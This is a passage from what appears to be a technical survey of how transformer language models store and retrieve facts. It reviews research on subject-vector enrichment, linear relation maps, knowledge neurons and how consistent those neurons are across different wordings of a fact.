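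Wang and colleagues tested more relations. They posed questions such as "What is the currency of Germany?" and inserted a vector for "capital" at the final position to get the answer "Berlin". They paired each subject with a wide range of original relations, some nonsensical. The model answered the inserted question in 72–92% of cases, depending on the relation, with 80% for company CEOs and 85% for company headquarters.

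Together, these results count against one version of query-dependent retrieval, in which a relation-first prompt makes the subject's position retrieve only the requested attribute and the final position relies on that attribute. They do not show that the subject's vector contains multiple attributes, because the results would be the same if the vector only identified Germany and a later component looked up the capital.

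### Traces of the relation in the subject's vector

The relation may still affect the subject's vector while leaving other information in place. *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (2024) tests this with phrases such as "the singer of 'Superstition'", inside prompts that ask for the singer's mother. The researchers applied vocabulary projection at the end of the phrase and measured the score of the first token of "Stevie Wonder". They then replaced "the singer" with an unsuitable relation, "a plagiarist". At the best layer, the right relation gave the higher score in 63% of cases for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model and 76% for the 70-billion one, where chance is 50%. When they instead replaced the song with "Thriller", the original phrase gave the higher score in 71% and 78% of cases.

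So the vector depends on the relation, but that dependence may not come from a lookup. "Singer" could make the names of all singers more likely, while "Superstition" makes everything connected with the song more likely. Adding the two effects would produce both results without any component that responds to the combination of song and relation. Detecting a lookup would require checking whether "singer" raises the score of "Stevie Wonder" more after "Superstition" than after "Thriller".

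Direct comparisons of word order are rarer and less informative. The special role of the first token complicates Geva and colleagues' comparison. Wang and colleagues repeated their tracing with two relation-first templates, including "Tell me that the {relation} of {subject} is". The relation still affected the final position before the subject did, but the gap was much less distinct than in subject-first prompts. The gap might have narrowed because an early lookup at the subject made the answer available sooner, but Wang and colleagues suspect a bias in how attention treats positions. Agarwal measured a gap of 10–16 layers using only relation-first prompts, so this order doesn't always remove the delay.

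*Patchscopes* (2024) took subject vectors from Wikipedia sentences that merely mention the subject, so that the original question would not influence them. It inserted each vector into GPT-J in place of the "x" in a prompt such as "The largest city in x" and checked whether the model named the right city within 20 tokens. Accuracy, averaged over the layers that supplied the vector, was 64% for the country a food comes from, 51% for currencies, 48% for company CEOs and 18% for constellations.

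The model could use these vectors to answer a question that had played no part in producing them, as relation-agnostic enrichment predicts. But the researchers counted a success if insertion at any layer worked. When the vector is inserted at an early layer, the remaining MLPs at "x" receive both the subject and the preceding relation as input and can look up the answer. Success at a late layer would be better evidence that the vector already contained the attribute, but the published averages do not separate early-layer from late-layer successes.

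The same limitation applies to studies that use this technique on chained questions. *Hopping Too Late* (2024) reports that the intermediate answer, such as the singer in a question about the singer's mother, generally becomes readable in early layers at the end of the phrase that describes it. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) could read entities from every step of a chain at the subject's last token in GPT-J and Llama-3-8B, most often the first intermediate entity. These results may not reflect broad recall about the subject, because the question asks for the whole chain and the layers that turn the copied vector into text can retrieve additional facts.

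## Reading facts from the subject's representation

A copied subject vector can work in a new question whether it contains the answer or only identifies the subject, so a more direct approach is to read attributes from the vector itself. If a decoder finds "Apple" in the vector at "Music", the attribute is decodable, but showing that the MLPs wrote it there, or that the model uses it to answer, requires separate evidence for each claim.

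### Linear maps from subject to answer

Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, asked how simple the step from subject to answer is. Let $s$ be the vector at the last-subject position after some chosen layer, and let $o$ be the last layer's vector at the final position. For a fixed relation, the computation between them is a function $o = F(s)$. This function is complicated, but near any one subject $s_0$ a linear approximation holds:

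$$F(s) \approx F(s_0) + W(s - s_0) = Ws + b$$

Here $W$ is the Jacobian of $F$ at $s_0$, the matrix of rates at which each entry of $o$ changes with each entry of $s$, and $b = F(s_0) - Ws_0$. Hernandez and colleagues averaged $W$ and $b$ over eight subjects and applied the resulting map to other subjects of the same relation. The averaged $W$ was too small to match how quickly the answer changes from one subject to another, so they multiplied it by a constant, 2.25 for GPT-J.

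They call a map faithful for a subject if the map's top word matches the model's prediction. They tested 47 relations, 26 of them factual, using only prompts that the model completed correctly. In 48% of the relations, the map was faithful for most subjects. The table shows some of the results for GPT-J.

| Relation | Different answers in the data | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Largest city of a country | 24 | 92% |
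| Capital of a country | 24 | 88% |
| Currency of a country | 23 | 58% |
| Company behind a product | 30 | 31% |
| Headquarters of a company | 163 | 21% |
| Mother of a person | 962 | 14% |
| Father of a person | 968 | 7% |
| CEO of a company | 287 | 6% |

### One vector, many maps

The success of these maps supports enrichment because they can all start from the same vector. One map takes France to Paris and another takes it to French, and the same two maps are used for every country. The maps also worked about as well on subject vectors from prompts that contained only the subject's name, so the vector doesn't need to be tailored to a particular question. They did much worse on raw embeddings, which means the early layers add something the maps rely on.

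However, $W$ comes from the model's own computation, so it can contain facts that the model stores in layers after the one where $s$ is read. Suppose $s$ is an arbitrary label for a company, and a later attention head stores the matrix from Nichani and colleagues' construction, which maps each label to the company's owner. That head's Jacobian is the matrix itself, so a map estimated from eight companies would give the right owner for a ninth, even though no company's vector contained its owner. This possibility is realistic. For capitals, the best results came from reading $s$ after layer 3 of GPT-J's 28 layers, so $W$ covers nearly all of the model's layers.

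A map trained on some subjects and tested on others avoids this problem, because its training doesn't include the facts about the test subjects. Ravfogel and colleagues' probes were trained and tested this way. In *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) trained a compact model that generates the maps for 79 relations at once. On subjects held out of training, the maps gave the right answer 42% of the time on average, compared with 30% for always guessing the relation's most common answer. The subject's vector therefore holds readable attributes, though this decoder recovered them only modestly better than guessing.

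Christ and colleagues also applied each relation's map to the subjects of other relations. Maps for the gender associated with an occupation, a university degree and a character trait were nearly interchangeable, each with a faithfulness of around 65%. Maps that output countries also worked on several kinds of subject. The researchers conclude that the maps extract broad properties such as gender or country rather than individual relations. This is consistent with the model enriching the subject's vector with broad properties, but it is weaker evidence that the vector also holds facts specific to one subject, such as who owns Beats Music.

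In *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether the relation matters. They estimated a Jacobian from the neutral prompt "{} is known for", using subjects of the same type, and used it to rank the whole vocabulary for each subject. They checked how highly the model's answers to specific questions, such as the country's capital, appeared in this ranking. Across 28 relations in OLMo-3-7B, relations whose answers ranked higher also had more faithful linear maps (rank correlation 0.74). In six other models, the correlation was between 0.43 and 0.69. For Geva and colleagues' attributes rate, the correlation was near zero or negative in all seven models.

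In a smaller experiment, Rohweder and colleagues split each linear map into its constant $b$ and its subject term $Ws$, then recombined the parts for 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city. Combining the constant for capitals with the subject term for largest cities gave the correct capital for 12 countries, the same number as the intact map for capitals. The constant alone gave none. The subject term apparently contains information about both cities, and the constant favors one of them. This resembles the enrichment account, in which the relation selects from a bundle of facts about the subject. However, the facts could still enter through $W$, and even the intact map was wrong for 10 of the 22 countries.

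### Relations for which the maps fail

GPT-J correctly named the CEOs of 69 companies, yet none of the linear methods that Hernandez and colleagues tried matched its answers more than 6% of the time. They infer that the model decodes these facts in a more complicated, non-linear way. This could be query-dependent retrieval.

The failures have other possible explanations. Hernandez and colleagues note that the relations with the worst results tend to have names of people or companies as answers, and suggest that a single layer may not be able to encode so many possible answers linearly. If so, the model could still enrich the subject's vector, but over several layers or in a form that a linear map cannot decode.

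Linear maps also tend to work better for relations whose subjects and attributes often occur together in the training data. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, counted these joint occurrences for GPT-J and two OLMo models. In the OLMo models, a relation's average count correlated at 0.82 with how well its linear map could be used to change the model's answers. Nearly perfect maps appeared consistently once the average reached about 1,000 joint occurrences in OLMo-7B and 2,000 in GPT-J. In the OLMo models, this happened regardless of when in training the relation reached the threshold. Facts about CEOs and parents may therefore lack good maps because they are rare in the training data, not because models handle these relations by a different mechanism.

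The Jacobian method can also miss linear structure. *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* (Valer, Gresele and colleagues, 2026) compared it with a linear probe trained to reproduce the model's answer probabilities. For the tense of a sentence, the probe agreed closely with both models tested, whereas the Jacobian method found no adequate map. The paper tested properties of whole sentences, with at most 20 possible answers, so the result doesn't show that a better probe would find a company's CEO. But it does mean that the Jacobian method's failure to find a map is poor evidence of non-linear storage.

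### From an athlete's name to a sport

None of these maps identifies the component that writes an attribute. *Fact Finding* (Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2023), a series of posts by a Google DeepMind team, examined this for a single relation by studying how Pythia 2.8B recalls whether an athlete plays baseball, basketball or American football. The team chose 1,500 athletes for whom the model gave the correct sport a probability above 50%. Athletes suited the study because a first name or surname alone rarely determines the sport.

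Counting layers from zero, the team found the following steps:

1. In layers 0 and 1, attention brings the parts of the name together at its last token.
2. The MLPs in layers 2–6 turn this combination into a vector from which a linear readout can recover the sport. Accuracy reached about 90% by layer 6 and leveled off around layer 8.
3. Later attention heads, above all head 20 in layer 16, read the sport from the name's last token and raise its score at the final position.

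Two interventions support the claim that the MLPs write the sport without using information from the question. When the prompt contained only the athlete's name, the sport could still be read with only a small loss of accuracy. The team also replaced all attention outputs from layer 2 onward with their averages, so that the MLPs processed only the combined name. With both changes, the readout was still 85% accurate at layer 6 and up to 94% accurate when the team included more layers.

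Both results are hard to explain if the vector holds only a label. Probes trained on some athletes also predicted the sports of others, so the vector encodes the sport in a similar way for different people. This is probably the clearest case of relation-agnostic enrichment in a pretrained model. But it covers one relation with three possible answers, and a sport is the kind of broad property that Christ and colleagues found that linear maps extract. As the team points out, the selected athletes may also include some whose sport the model guessed correctly by luck.

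### The search for individual neurons

The Google DeepMind team tested two explanations of how neurons in the MLPs of layers 2–6 look up facts.

Under the simpler hypothesis, individual neurons each recognize a full name and write every known fact about that person. The MLPs would then work in parallel, and the same neurons would matter for all of a person's facts. Neither prediction held. Cutting the connections between the MLPs clearly harmed the model's performance, so later MLPs depend on what earlier ones compute. The team also removed neurons one at a time and measured the effect on nine facts about Michael Jordan. A neuron's importance for one fact barely predicted its importance for another.

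The other explanation has two stages. Early MLPs scramble each name into a distinctive code, so that "Michael Jordan" no longer resembles "Michael Smith", and later MLPs use the code to look up the sport. If these stages were fully separate, the sport should be unreadable during the scrambling and then appear abruptly. Instead, it became readable gradually, though with a marked rise between layers 4 and 5. The early MLPs also responded more strongly to known names than to unknown ones, which scrambling alone would not explain. A mixture of scrambling and lookup remains possible, but the team found that version very hard to test.

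One neuron, in layer 5, responded more to baseball players than to other athletes. Removing it raised the model's average loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. But the neuron also responded to unrelated text, such as "External" in "External links", and part of its effect was to amplify information that earlier layers had written.

The team considers its attempt at a full explanation mostly a failure. Memorized facts may have little structure to find, since knowing Michael Jordan's sport doesn't help predict anyone else's. However, different neurons can write different facts about Michael Jordan at the same position, before the model has processed any question. Enrichment therefore does not require one neuron per subject, which is the useful result for the dispute.

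### Whether the model uses what can be read

An attribute can be readable from the subject's vector even when the model gives a different answer. Hernandez and colleagues gave GPT-J misleading prompts, such as one that stated twice that the capital of England is Oslo and then asked the model to complete the sentence again. The model gave the true answer on 2% of these prompts, but a linear map applied to the vector at the subject's last mention ranked the true answer first on 54%.

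To test whether the model normally uses the information that the maps read, they ran the maps in reverse. Let $o$ be the answer vector for Miles Davis, who plays the trumpet, and $o'$ the one for Cat Stevens, who plays the guitar. The change to the subject's vector that should turn one answer into the other is

$$\Delta s = W^{-1}(o' - o)$$

In practice, they inverted only the strongest components of $W$, because the weak ones mostly amplify noise. They added $\Delta s$ to the vector for Miles Davis and let the remaining layers run as usual. The edit succeeded if the model's top prediction became "guitar". Averaged over all relations, 81% of edits succeeded. The rate was 99% for capitals but only 31% for CEOs and 28% for fathers. In those two relations, edits still worked far more often than the maps predicted the answer, so the maps capture some of what controls it.

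This is good evidence that the model depends on the directions the maps identify, but those directions may encode more than the instrument. $\Delta s$ is designed to approximate the difference between the two musicians' vectors, so the edit might also make Miles Davis resemble Cat Stevens in other ways. The success rate covers only the edited relation. A stricter test would check whether the model still gives Miles Davis's birthplace correctly, much as Ravfogel and colleagues checked other relations in their small models.

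To trace how the model uses the attribute, Nanda and colleagues inserted activations from athletes who play other sports along single paths through the model. They found that the most important heads affect the output directly, without needing a later MLP to convert an athlete's identity into a sport. They then replaced everything from layer 16 onward at the name's last token with a readout built from the weights of head 20 and the output directions for the three sports. Accuracy fell only from 100% to 98%. For this relation, then, there is evidence that the sport is decodable, that the MLPs write it and that attention heads use it.

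### Reading the relation from attention heads

*Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* uses linear probes to identify the relation, rather than the attribute, from the model's state just before it writes the attribute. The researchers had four Llama and Qwen models fill in sentences with the subject and attribute blanked out. With five examples of each of five relations, probes on the contributions of individual attention heads were 90–91% accurate, where chance is 20%. Probes on the combined attention state were 75–87% accurate.

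When the researchers kept only what each head copied from the subject's last token, accuracy fell to about 65%. Most of the readable information about the relation evidently comes from other tokens. The 65% accuracy doesn't show that the subject's vector is independent of the question, because the models had already processed the whole sentence, apart from the two blanks, before they generated the subject's name. The heads' attention weights could also differ between relations, even if the subject's vector did not.

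The probes worked better for more specific relations. In a harder test with 16 relations, Llama-3.1-8B's score, which combines precision and recall, ranged from 40% for "part of" to 99% for "constellation". Precision tended to be lower for relations with more possible attributes and for those whose subjects and attributes are also linked by many other relations. It was higher when the probe could rely on fewer heads. These are correlations, and the researchers stress that identifying the heads a probe relies on explains the probe's decision, not the model's computation.

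Recognizing a relation is also much easier than finding the attribute. Constellations were the easiest relation to identify in that test, but in GPT-J, Hernandez and colleagues' linear map from a star to its constellation was faithful for only 41% of stars, and edits based on it succeeded only 27% of the time.

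## Neurons at the final position that raise the answer

At the final position the model has access to the whole query, so an MLP neuron there can respond to the subject and the relation together. The best-known claim about such neurons is the knowledge neuron thesis, which comes from work on BERT, a model that fills in missing words. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) proposed in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* that a handful of MLP neurons express each fact.

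### Scoring and filtering neurons

Dai and colleagues gave BERT prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is ___" and measured how much each neuron contributed to the right answer. Let $\bar{w}$ be a neuron's normal activation, and let $P(w)$ be the probability of "Dublin" when that neuron has activation $w$ instead. The neuron's score is

$$\mathrm{Attr} = \bar{w} \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha \bar{w})}{\partial w}\, d\alpha$$

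This method, integrated gradients, raises the neuron's activation from zero to its normal value (in 20 steps, in practice) and adds up the slopes along the way. The slope at the normal value alone could understate the neuron's effect, because the probability may have leveled off by then.

Since the formula varies only one neuron, the integral equals $P(\bar{w}) - P(0)$, which is how much the answer's probability falls when that neuron is ablated by setting it to zero. If "Dublin" has a probability of 0.40 normally and 0.30 with the neuron at zero, the attribution score is 0.10.

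A neuron can also score highly because it helps with grammar or word choice. To filter out such neurons, Dai and colleagues used several wordings of each fact, 8.63 on average. For each prompt, they kept the neurons that scored at least 20% of the highest score, and then retained those shared by more than 70% of the prompts. For each relation, they adjusted the 70% threshold until the average number of neurons per fact was between two and five.

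The procedure found an average of 4.13 neurons per fact, out of 36,864 in the model. It aims for a number in this range, so the figure is not evidence that BERT stores each fact in so few neurons. Most of the neurons were in the topmost of BERT's 12 layers. Some neurons must also be shared between facts, because 27,738 facts with about four neurons each average three facts for every neuron in the model.

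### What the neurons did in BERT

The table compares these neurons with a baseline that picks neurons by their activation alone and applies the same filter.

| | By attribution | By activation |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons per fact | 4.13 | 3.96 |
| Shared by two facts with the same relation | 1.23 | 2.85 |
| Shared by two facts with different relations | 0.09 | 1.92 |
| Relative change in the answer's probability when set to zero | −29.03% | −1.47% |
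| Relative change when doubled | +31.17% | −1.27% |

Suppressing these neurons lowers the answer's probability partly because the method selects neurons whose removal has that effect. Doubling their activations is a more informative test, because the score used to select them only covers activations between zero and the normal value.

Dai and colleagues also tested the neurons on text from the web. The neurons' average activation was 0.485 when the text contained both the subject and the answer, with the answer masked, and 0.019 when the text contained the subject but a random word was masked. The kind of word BERT has to predict also differs between these conditions, so a neuron that responds whenever BERT has to predict a city name could produce the same gap.

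Individual examples are better evidence that the relation matters. For Ireland and Dublin, the two texts that activated the neurons most (6.36 and 5.77) both called Dublin the capital. The two that activated them least (1.27 and −0.30) also mentioned Ireland and had "Dublin" as the masked word, but did not mention the capital relation. These four texts are the extremes of a larger collection, so average activations for texts with and without the relation would be more useful.

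In a small editing experiment, Dai and colleagues changed the value vectors of about four neurons per fact by subtracting the old answer's embedding and adding eight times the new answer's. BERT's answer changed in 48.5% of cases and became the intended new answer in 34.4%, compared with 4.7% and 0% when they edited random neurons. But adding a word's embedding to the value vector of any strongly active neuron should promote that word, whether or not the neuron stored the old fact. Random neurons may be barely active at the relevant position, so equally active neurons would have been a fairer control.

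Some of the neurons seem to serve a whole relation. When Dai and colleagues erased the value vectors of the 20 neurons that recurred most often for places of birth, BERT's perplexity on that relation rose from 1,450 to 2,996, while its perplexity on other relations rose by only 1.1%. (A perplexity of 1,450 is equivalent to choosing evenly among 1,450 words, so BERT knew few of these birthplaces to begin with.)

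### Why the position matters

Dai and colleagues measured all these activations at the masked token, where BERT predicts the answer. By the upper layers, attention may have moved information about both the subject and the relation to that position, so if the neurons there store facts, the retrieval is query-dependent.

That conclusion depends on where Dai and colleagues searched. They did not score neurons at the subject's position, so their results do not show that BERT leaves the subject unenriched. The concentration in the top layers is also less surprising at the masked token's position, because the output layer takes that token's vector as input and neurons just below it have an immediate effect.

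### Value neurons and query neurons

The corresponding place in a decoder-only model is the final position. In *One Mind, Many Tongues*, Cao, Chen and colleagues (2024) extended integrated gradients to such models and to seven languages. They argue that zero is a poor starting point because a neuron with zero activation can still carry information, so they derive starting values from prompts in which a neutral token replaces one word at a time. Many of the neurons that mattered for a fact across languages were in the last few layers, much as in BERT.

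Yu and Ananiadou (2023), in *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, give a more detailed picture of GPT-2 Large and Llama-7B. They used questions whose answers were languages, capitals, countries, colors, numbers or months, and kept those for which the right answer ranked in the model's top ten and above all others of its type. Their method needs no gradients. If $x$ is the vector at the final position just before an MLP writes to it, and $v$ is what one neuron adds, the neuron's score for the answer $a$ is

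$$\log p(a \mid x + v) - \log p(a \mid x)$$

where $p$ comes from applying the output layer directly. Yu and Ananiadou call the high scorers value neurons. They also score neurons inside attention heads this way, treating each dimension of a head as a neuron.

A second score finds the query neurons that activate the value neurons. An MLP neuron's activation depends on the inner product of its key $k$ with the residual stream, and the stream is a sum of earlier contributions $u_1, u_2, \dots$, so the product splits into parts:

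$$k \cdot (u_1 + u_2 + \dots) = k \cdot u_1 + k \cdot u_2 + \dots$$

The earlier components with the largest contributions activate the neuron most. Yu and Ananiadou then set the neurons they had found to zero.

| Neurons set to zero | Loss of answer probability, GPT-2 Large | Llama-7B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 MLP value neurons | from 7.1% to 3.4% | from 21.5% to 9.2% |
| 100 MLP and 200 attention value neurons | 99.2% of the original | 99.6% of the original |
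| 1,000 query neurons in shallow MLPs | 95% of the original | 95% of the original |

Removing 300 random neurons cost 0.14% of the probability, and removing 1,000 cost 1.1%.

The value neurons were all in deep layers. The MLP value neurons took their input mainly from attention in the middle-to-deep layers, and the attention neurons depended on MLP neurons in shallow and middle layers. This order resembles the three-stage picture with an extra MLP step at the end. The search for shallow query neurons covered every position in the prompt, so it may have found neurons that enrich the subject as well as neurons that only recognize it.

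The large effects do not mean that 300 neurons store a fact, because Yu and Ananiadou selected neurons separately for each prompt, using the right answer to score them. The same search run on a wrong answer would return the neurons that raise that answer most. In Llama-7B, the MLP neurons that raised the correct capital had a combined score of 77.6, but the total over all MLP neurons was only 5.1, because thousands of neurons that each lowered it slightly canceled most of the gain. The top 100 neurons scored 6.3, about the same as the total, but many others also contributed.

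Many value neurons recur across facts. On average, about 83 of the top 300 in GPT-2 Large, and 42 in Llama-7B, appeared in more than half of the prompts for a given type of answer. One GPT-2 neuron in layer 29 promotes Chile, Nicaragua, Finland, Ireland, Belarus and several other countries. It narrows the answer to a country, but something else must determine which country.

### Neurons tied to a relation

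Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models*, looked for neurons that respond to a relation regardless of the subject. For each of 12 relations, they ranked the MLP neurons of Llama-2 7B and 13B by how well their activation distinguished prompts with that relation from prompts with others. They then set the top 3,000 neurons to zero (the 7B model has about 836,000) and tested the models on 50 new facts whose subjects were not used in the search.

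Accuracy fell clearly for most relations, while removing 3,000 random neurons made little difference. Removing only 50 neurons lowered accuracy from 80% to 50% for the constellations of stars, but accuracy for people's occupations was still about 20% after 50,000 were removed. The neurons also act together. In the 7B model, 103 answers stayed the same when the top 1,000 neurons were removed but changed when the top 3,000 were. Removing only the additional 2,000 neurons changed just 25 of those answers.

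These neurons can't each hold a single fact, since removing them damages facts about subjects that the search never used. But they may not represent the relation itself. Only the prompts about constellations are about stars, so a neuron that responds to star names would distinguish them as well as one that represents the relation. Liu and colleagues partly checked for this by searching separately for neurons that respond to concepts such as "company" or "landmark". The two groups of neurons overlapped considerably for some relations, including company CEOs, but most neurons belonged to only one group.

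The token position where these neurons act is less clear than in the other studies. Liu and colleagues averaged each neuron's activation over all the tokens in the prompt, and most of the neurons they found were in the middle layers. Some may simply detect the word "CEO" and pass that information on, a signal that both accounts of retrieval require.

### The same method applied to grammar

In *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied the attribution method of Dai and colleagues to grammar. In their main test, they masked the determiner in sentences such as "Carl cures those horses", where "that" would be ungrammatical, and searched for neurons in BERT that supported the correct determiner. They used 1,000 sentence contexts for each of 283 combinations of determiner and noun.

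One neuron in layer 9 (counting from zero) appeared for every combination with "these" or "those" and for none with "this" or "that". A neuron in layer 10 appeared for most singular combinations and no plural ones. By the usual measures, grammatical patterns were about as localized as facts, and the neurons for both were in the same top layers.

Suppressing the plural neuron made other plural words, such as "both" and "several", less likely and most singular ones more likely. It also lowered the probability of "scattered", which is grammatical with a singular noun, as in "scattered rioting", but occurs more often with plurals. Niu and colleagues take this as a sign that the neuron reflects word co-occurrence rather than a grammatical rule.

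These shifts seldom changed which word BERT preferred. In the test with the largest effect, the share of sentences where it favored the correct determiner fell from 100% to 94.8%. In three other tests, that share fell by 2.0 to 2.7 percentage points. For facts, Niu and colleagues cite an earlier evaluation of knowledge-neuron editing, in which edits succeeded 1.66% to 47.86% of the time across two models and two datasets. They conclude that MLPs store "token expression patterns", not knowledge.

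They argue that a system that knows a fact should be able to use it in both directions and with synonyms. They also tested ROME, the weight-editing method that Meng and colleagues developed from causal tracing, against this standard. After an edit made GPT-2 XL name Rome as the capital of Canada, the model still completed "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". After another edit made it say that people with a toothache should see a lawyer, it still said that people with "tooth pain" should see a dentist.

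The grammar result shows that a few influential neurons can be found for grammar as well as for facts. The neurons found for facts may still store factual associations, because one memory could hold both kinds. The low rate of changed predictions could mean either that the neurons only adjust a decision made elsewhere or that many other neurons hold the same information. Yu and Ananiadou nearly eliminated the right answer by removing 300 neurons, which fits the second explanation but doesn't establish it because of how they chose the neurons.

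*The Knowledge Microscope* (2025) agrees that individual knowledge neurons have limited effects and are hard to interpret, but attributes this to using neurons as the unit of analysis. It instead studies features, which are computed from the model's activations, and reports that they have larger effects on factual answers. The most influential features came from the residual stream after the MLP, which also contains information added by attention. Garcia and colleagues still cite Dai and colleagues' work as strong evidence that MLPs store facts, along with studies of neurons at the subject's position.

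### Storing the fact or amplifying it

A neuron that reliably raises "Apple" after "Beats Music is owned by" may not store the fact. Attention may have already brought "Apple" to the final position, and the neuron may only amplify it. Chughtai and colleagues describe attention heads that extract the correct attribute from the subject, so the answer would often already be there for the neuron to amplify.

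We can extend the first section's toy calculation to see what an experiment would have to vary. The storing neuron is the one that responded only when Beats Music and "owned by" were both present, with key $s + r$ and constant $-1.5$. The amplifying neuron has constant $-0.1$ and key $a$, a vector for Apple that is perpendicular to $s$ and $r$. Both neurons have the value $a$.

| Vector at the final position | Storing neuron | Amplifying neuron |
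|---|---|---|
| $s + r + 0.6a$ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $s + r$ | 0.5 | 0 |
| $r + 0.6a$ | 0 | 0.5 |

In the normal run (first row), the neurons behave identically. Setting either to zero lowers "Apple", and doubling either raises it. A researcher therefore cannot distinguish them by suppression or amplification, or by an attribution score based on the same effects. They behave differently only if the researcher removes the answer from each neuron's input while leaving the subject and relation, or does the reverse.

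The findings on query neurons suggest amplification in some cases. Yu and Ananiadou found that several attention layers that activate the MLP value neurons also raise the answer directly, including layers 16, 18, 19 and 21 in Llama-7B for languages, capitals and countries. But these layers may also deliver the subject, and we can't tell from the inner products whether the subject or the answer activates the neurons. Subtracting only the answer's direction from the attention output would be a more decisive test.

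*Darkness Visible* makes the strongest case for amplification, based on the last MLP of the smallest GPT-2. Dai and colleagues' scoring method, applied to 20 factual prompts, ranked largely the same neurons highest each time, and eight neurons were in the top 20 for at least 16 prompts. If these neurons stored separate facts, they should differ more between a prompt involving Paris and one involving Jupiter. Setting each prompt's top 20 neurons to zero raised the probability of the right answer by an average of 8.0 percentage points.

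This increase is odd, because removing a single neuron with a positive score should lower the answer's probability. The neurons may interact when removed together, or the ranking may have included neurons with large negative scores. Another test in the paper, which is easier to interpret, added up the contributions of the MLP's other neurons without the rest of the residual stream. The right answer was among the top ten words for only 18 of 160 prompts. "Second" ranked first after "300,000 km per", but "Paris" ranked 6,092nd for a prompt about France. This MLP evidently doesn't retrieve most answers by itself. But it is only the last layer's MLP in a small model, and Yu and Ananiadou found value neurons in Llama-7B from layer 17 of 32 onward.

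Experiments on whole MLPs suggest a third possibility besides supplying the particular fact or simple amplification. Merullo and colleagues took the output of the layer 19 MLP in GPT-2 Medium from a prompt where it turned Poland into Warsaw. They added this vector to the residual stream in other contexts, including meaningless repeated patterns. When the stream represented China, the vector promoted China's capital. A single vector that works for many countries can't contain each one's capital, so either the country's own vector or later layers must help determine the city.

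Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024), in *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, reached a similar result by breaking down MLP outputs. They used 225 prompts about 15 countries and approximated the output $m$ of each MLP in the smallest GPT-2 as

$$m \approx b + \sum_h c_h a_h + c_x x$$

where $a_h$ is the output of head $h$ in the same layer, $x$ is the vector entering the layer, and $b$ is a constant vector. A positive $c_h$ means that the MLP amplifies a head's contribution, and a negative one means that it partly erases it. In layer 9, the coefficient was 0.08 for head 8, which carries the country to the final position, and negative for nearly all the other heads, down to −0.64. The MLP thus makes the country's name stand out mainly by weakening what the other heads wrote.

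Lv and colleagues argue that the constant $b$ in certain deep layers moves the residual stream from the country toward its capital. Because their formula uses the same $b$ for every country, it could favor capitals in general but not Paris over Warsaw. The specific city must come from elsewhere. Head 8 is one likely source, because its weights map some countries to their capitals even from raw embeddings.

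Capitals may be an especially favorable case for such a shared step. Geva and colleagues and Fierro and colleagues each found prompts for which an MLP produced the answer and no attention sublayer did. The facts in those prompts are better candidates for storage in late MLPs.

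## Comparing the neurons found for different wordings of a fact

If a few fixed MLP neurons store a fact, an attribution method should find the same neurons however the query is worded. Dai and colleagues assumed this in their search and kept only the neurons that recurred across most wordings of a fact. Chen and colleagues compared the neurons found for each wording separately. For most facts in LLaMA3-8b, these sets barely overlapped, so Chen and colleagues concluded that the neurons are associated with queries rather than facts.

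### The consistency score

Let $\mathcal{N}_i$ be the set of neurons that the method finds for wording $i$ of a fact. A strict score divides the number of neurons in every set by the number in at least one:

$$CS_{\text{orig}} = \frac{|\mathcal{N}_1 \cap \dots \cap \mathcal{N}_k|}{|\mathcal{N}_1 \cup \dots \cup \mathcal{N}_k|}$$

Under this score, a neuron does not count as shared if the method misses it for even one wording. Chen and colleagues therefore relax the numerator to include any neuron that appears in at least two sets.

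Suppose three wordings of a fact produce the neuron sets {A, B, C}, {A, B, D} and {A, E, F}. Only one of the six different neurons, A, is in all three sets, so the strict score is 1/6, or 0.17. The relaxed score also counts B, which is in two sets, so it is 2/6, or 0.33. A fact counts as consistent if its relaxed score is above 0.1.

A fact can miss even that low cutoff while having several stable neurons, because each extra wording can add one-off neurons to the denominator. The queries came from ParaRel, which has about nine wordings per relation. If four neurons appeared for all nine wordings, and each wording added five neurons of its own, the score would be 4/(4 + 45), or about 0.08. The fact would count as inconsistent, even though four stable neurons is about as many as Dai and colleagues found per fact.

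### Overlap in three models

Chen and colleagues scored 27,610 facts covering 36 relations. They used Dai and colleagues' method and two other versions of integrated gradients, which start from prompts where neutral tokens replace words. The ranges in the table cover the results from all three methods.

| | GPT-2 | LLaMA2-7b | LLaMA3-8b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts that all three methods class as inconsistent | 42% | 55% | 77% |
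| Average score of consistent facts | 0.21–0.25 | 0.20–0.21 | 0.16–0.19 |
| Average score of inconsistent facts | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

Even for the consistent facts in LLaMA3-8b, over 80% of the neurons appeared for only one wording. The split between consistent and inconsistent facts is somewhat arbitrary. Calculating the cutoff from the data, instead of fixing it at 0.1, lowers the inconsistent share to 70% in LLaMA3-8b and raises it to 53% in GPT-2. The three methods are variants of the same technique, so their agreement is weaker support than it seems.

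A small change of wording can change which neurons activate. In an example from Chen and colleagues, "has the position of" and "holds the position of" activated similar neurons for Suleiman I, a shah, but different ones for Christoph Ahlhaus, a mayor. The verb changed in the same way for both men, so that change alone can't explain why the neurons differed more for Ahlhaus.

### Erasing the neurons

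To test whether the overlap matters, Chen and colleagues set the MLP weights of selected neurons to zero, erasing either the neurons found for one wording or the union of those found for all wordings. In the LLaMA3-8b results below, the first two scores are the shares of queries that the model answered wrongly after the erasure, and the third is the share of unrelated answers that stayed the same.

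| Facts | Neurons erased | Same query | Other wordings | Unrelated queries | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | One wording's | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 4% |
| Inconsistent | One wording's | 0.34 | 0.04 | 0.90 | 5% |
| Consistent | Union | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 18% |
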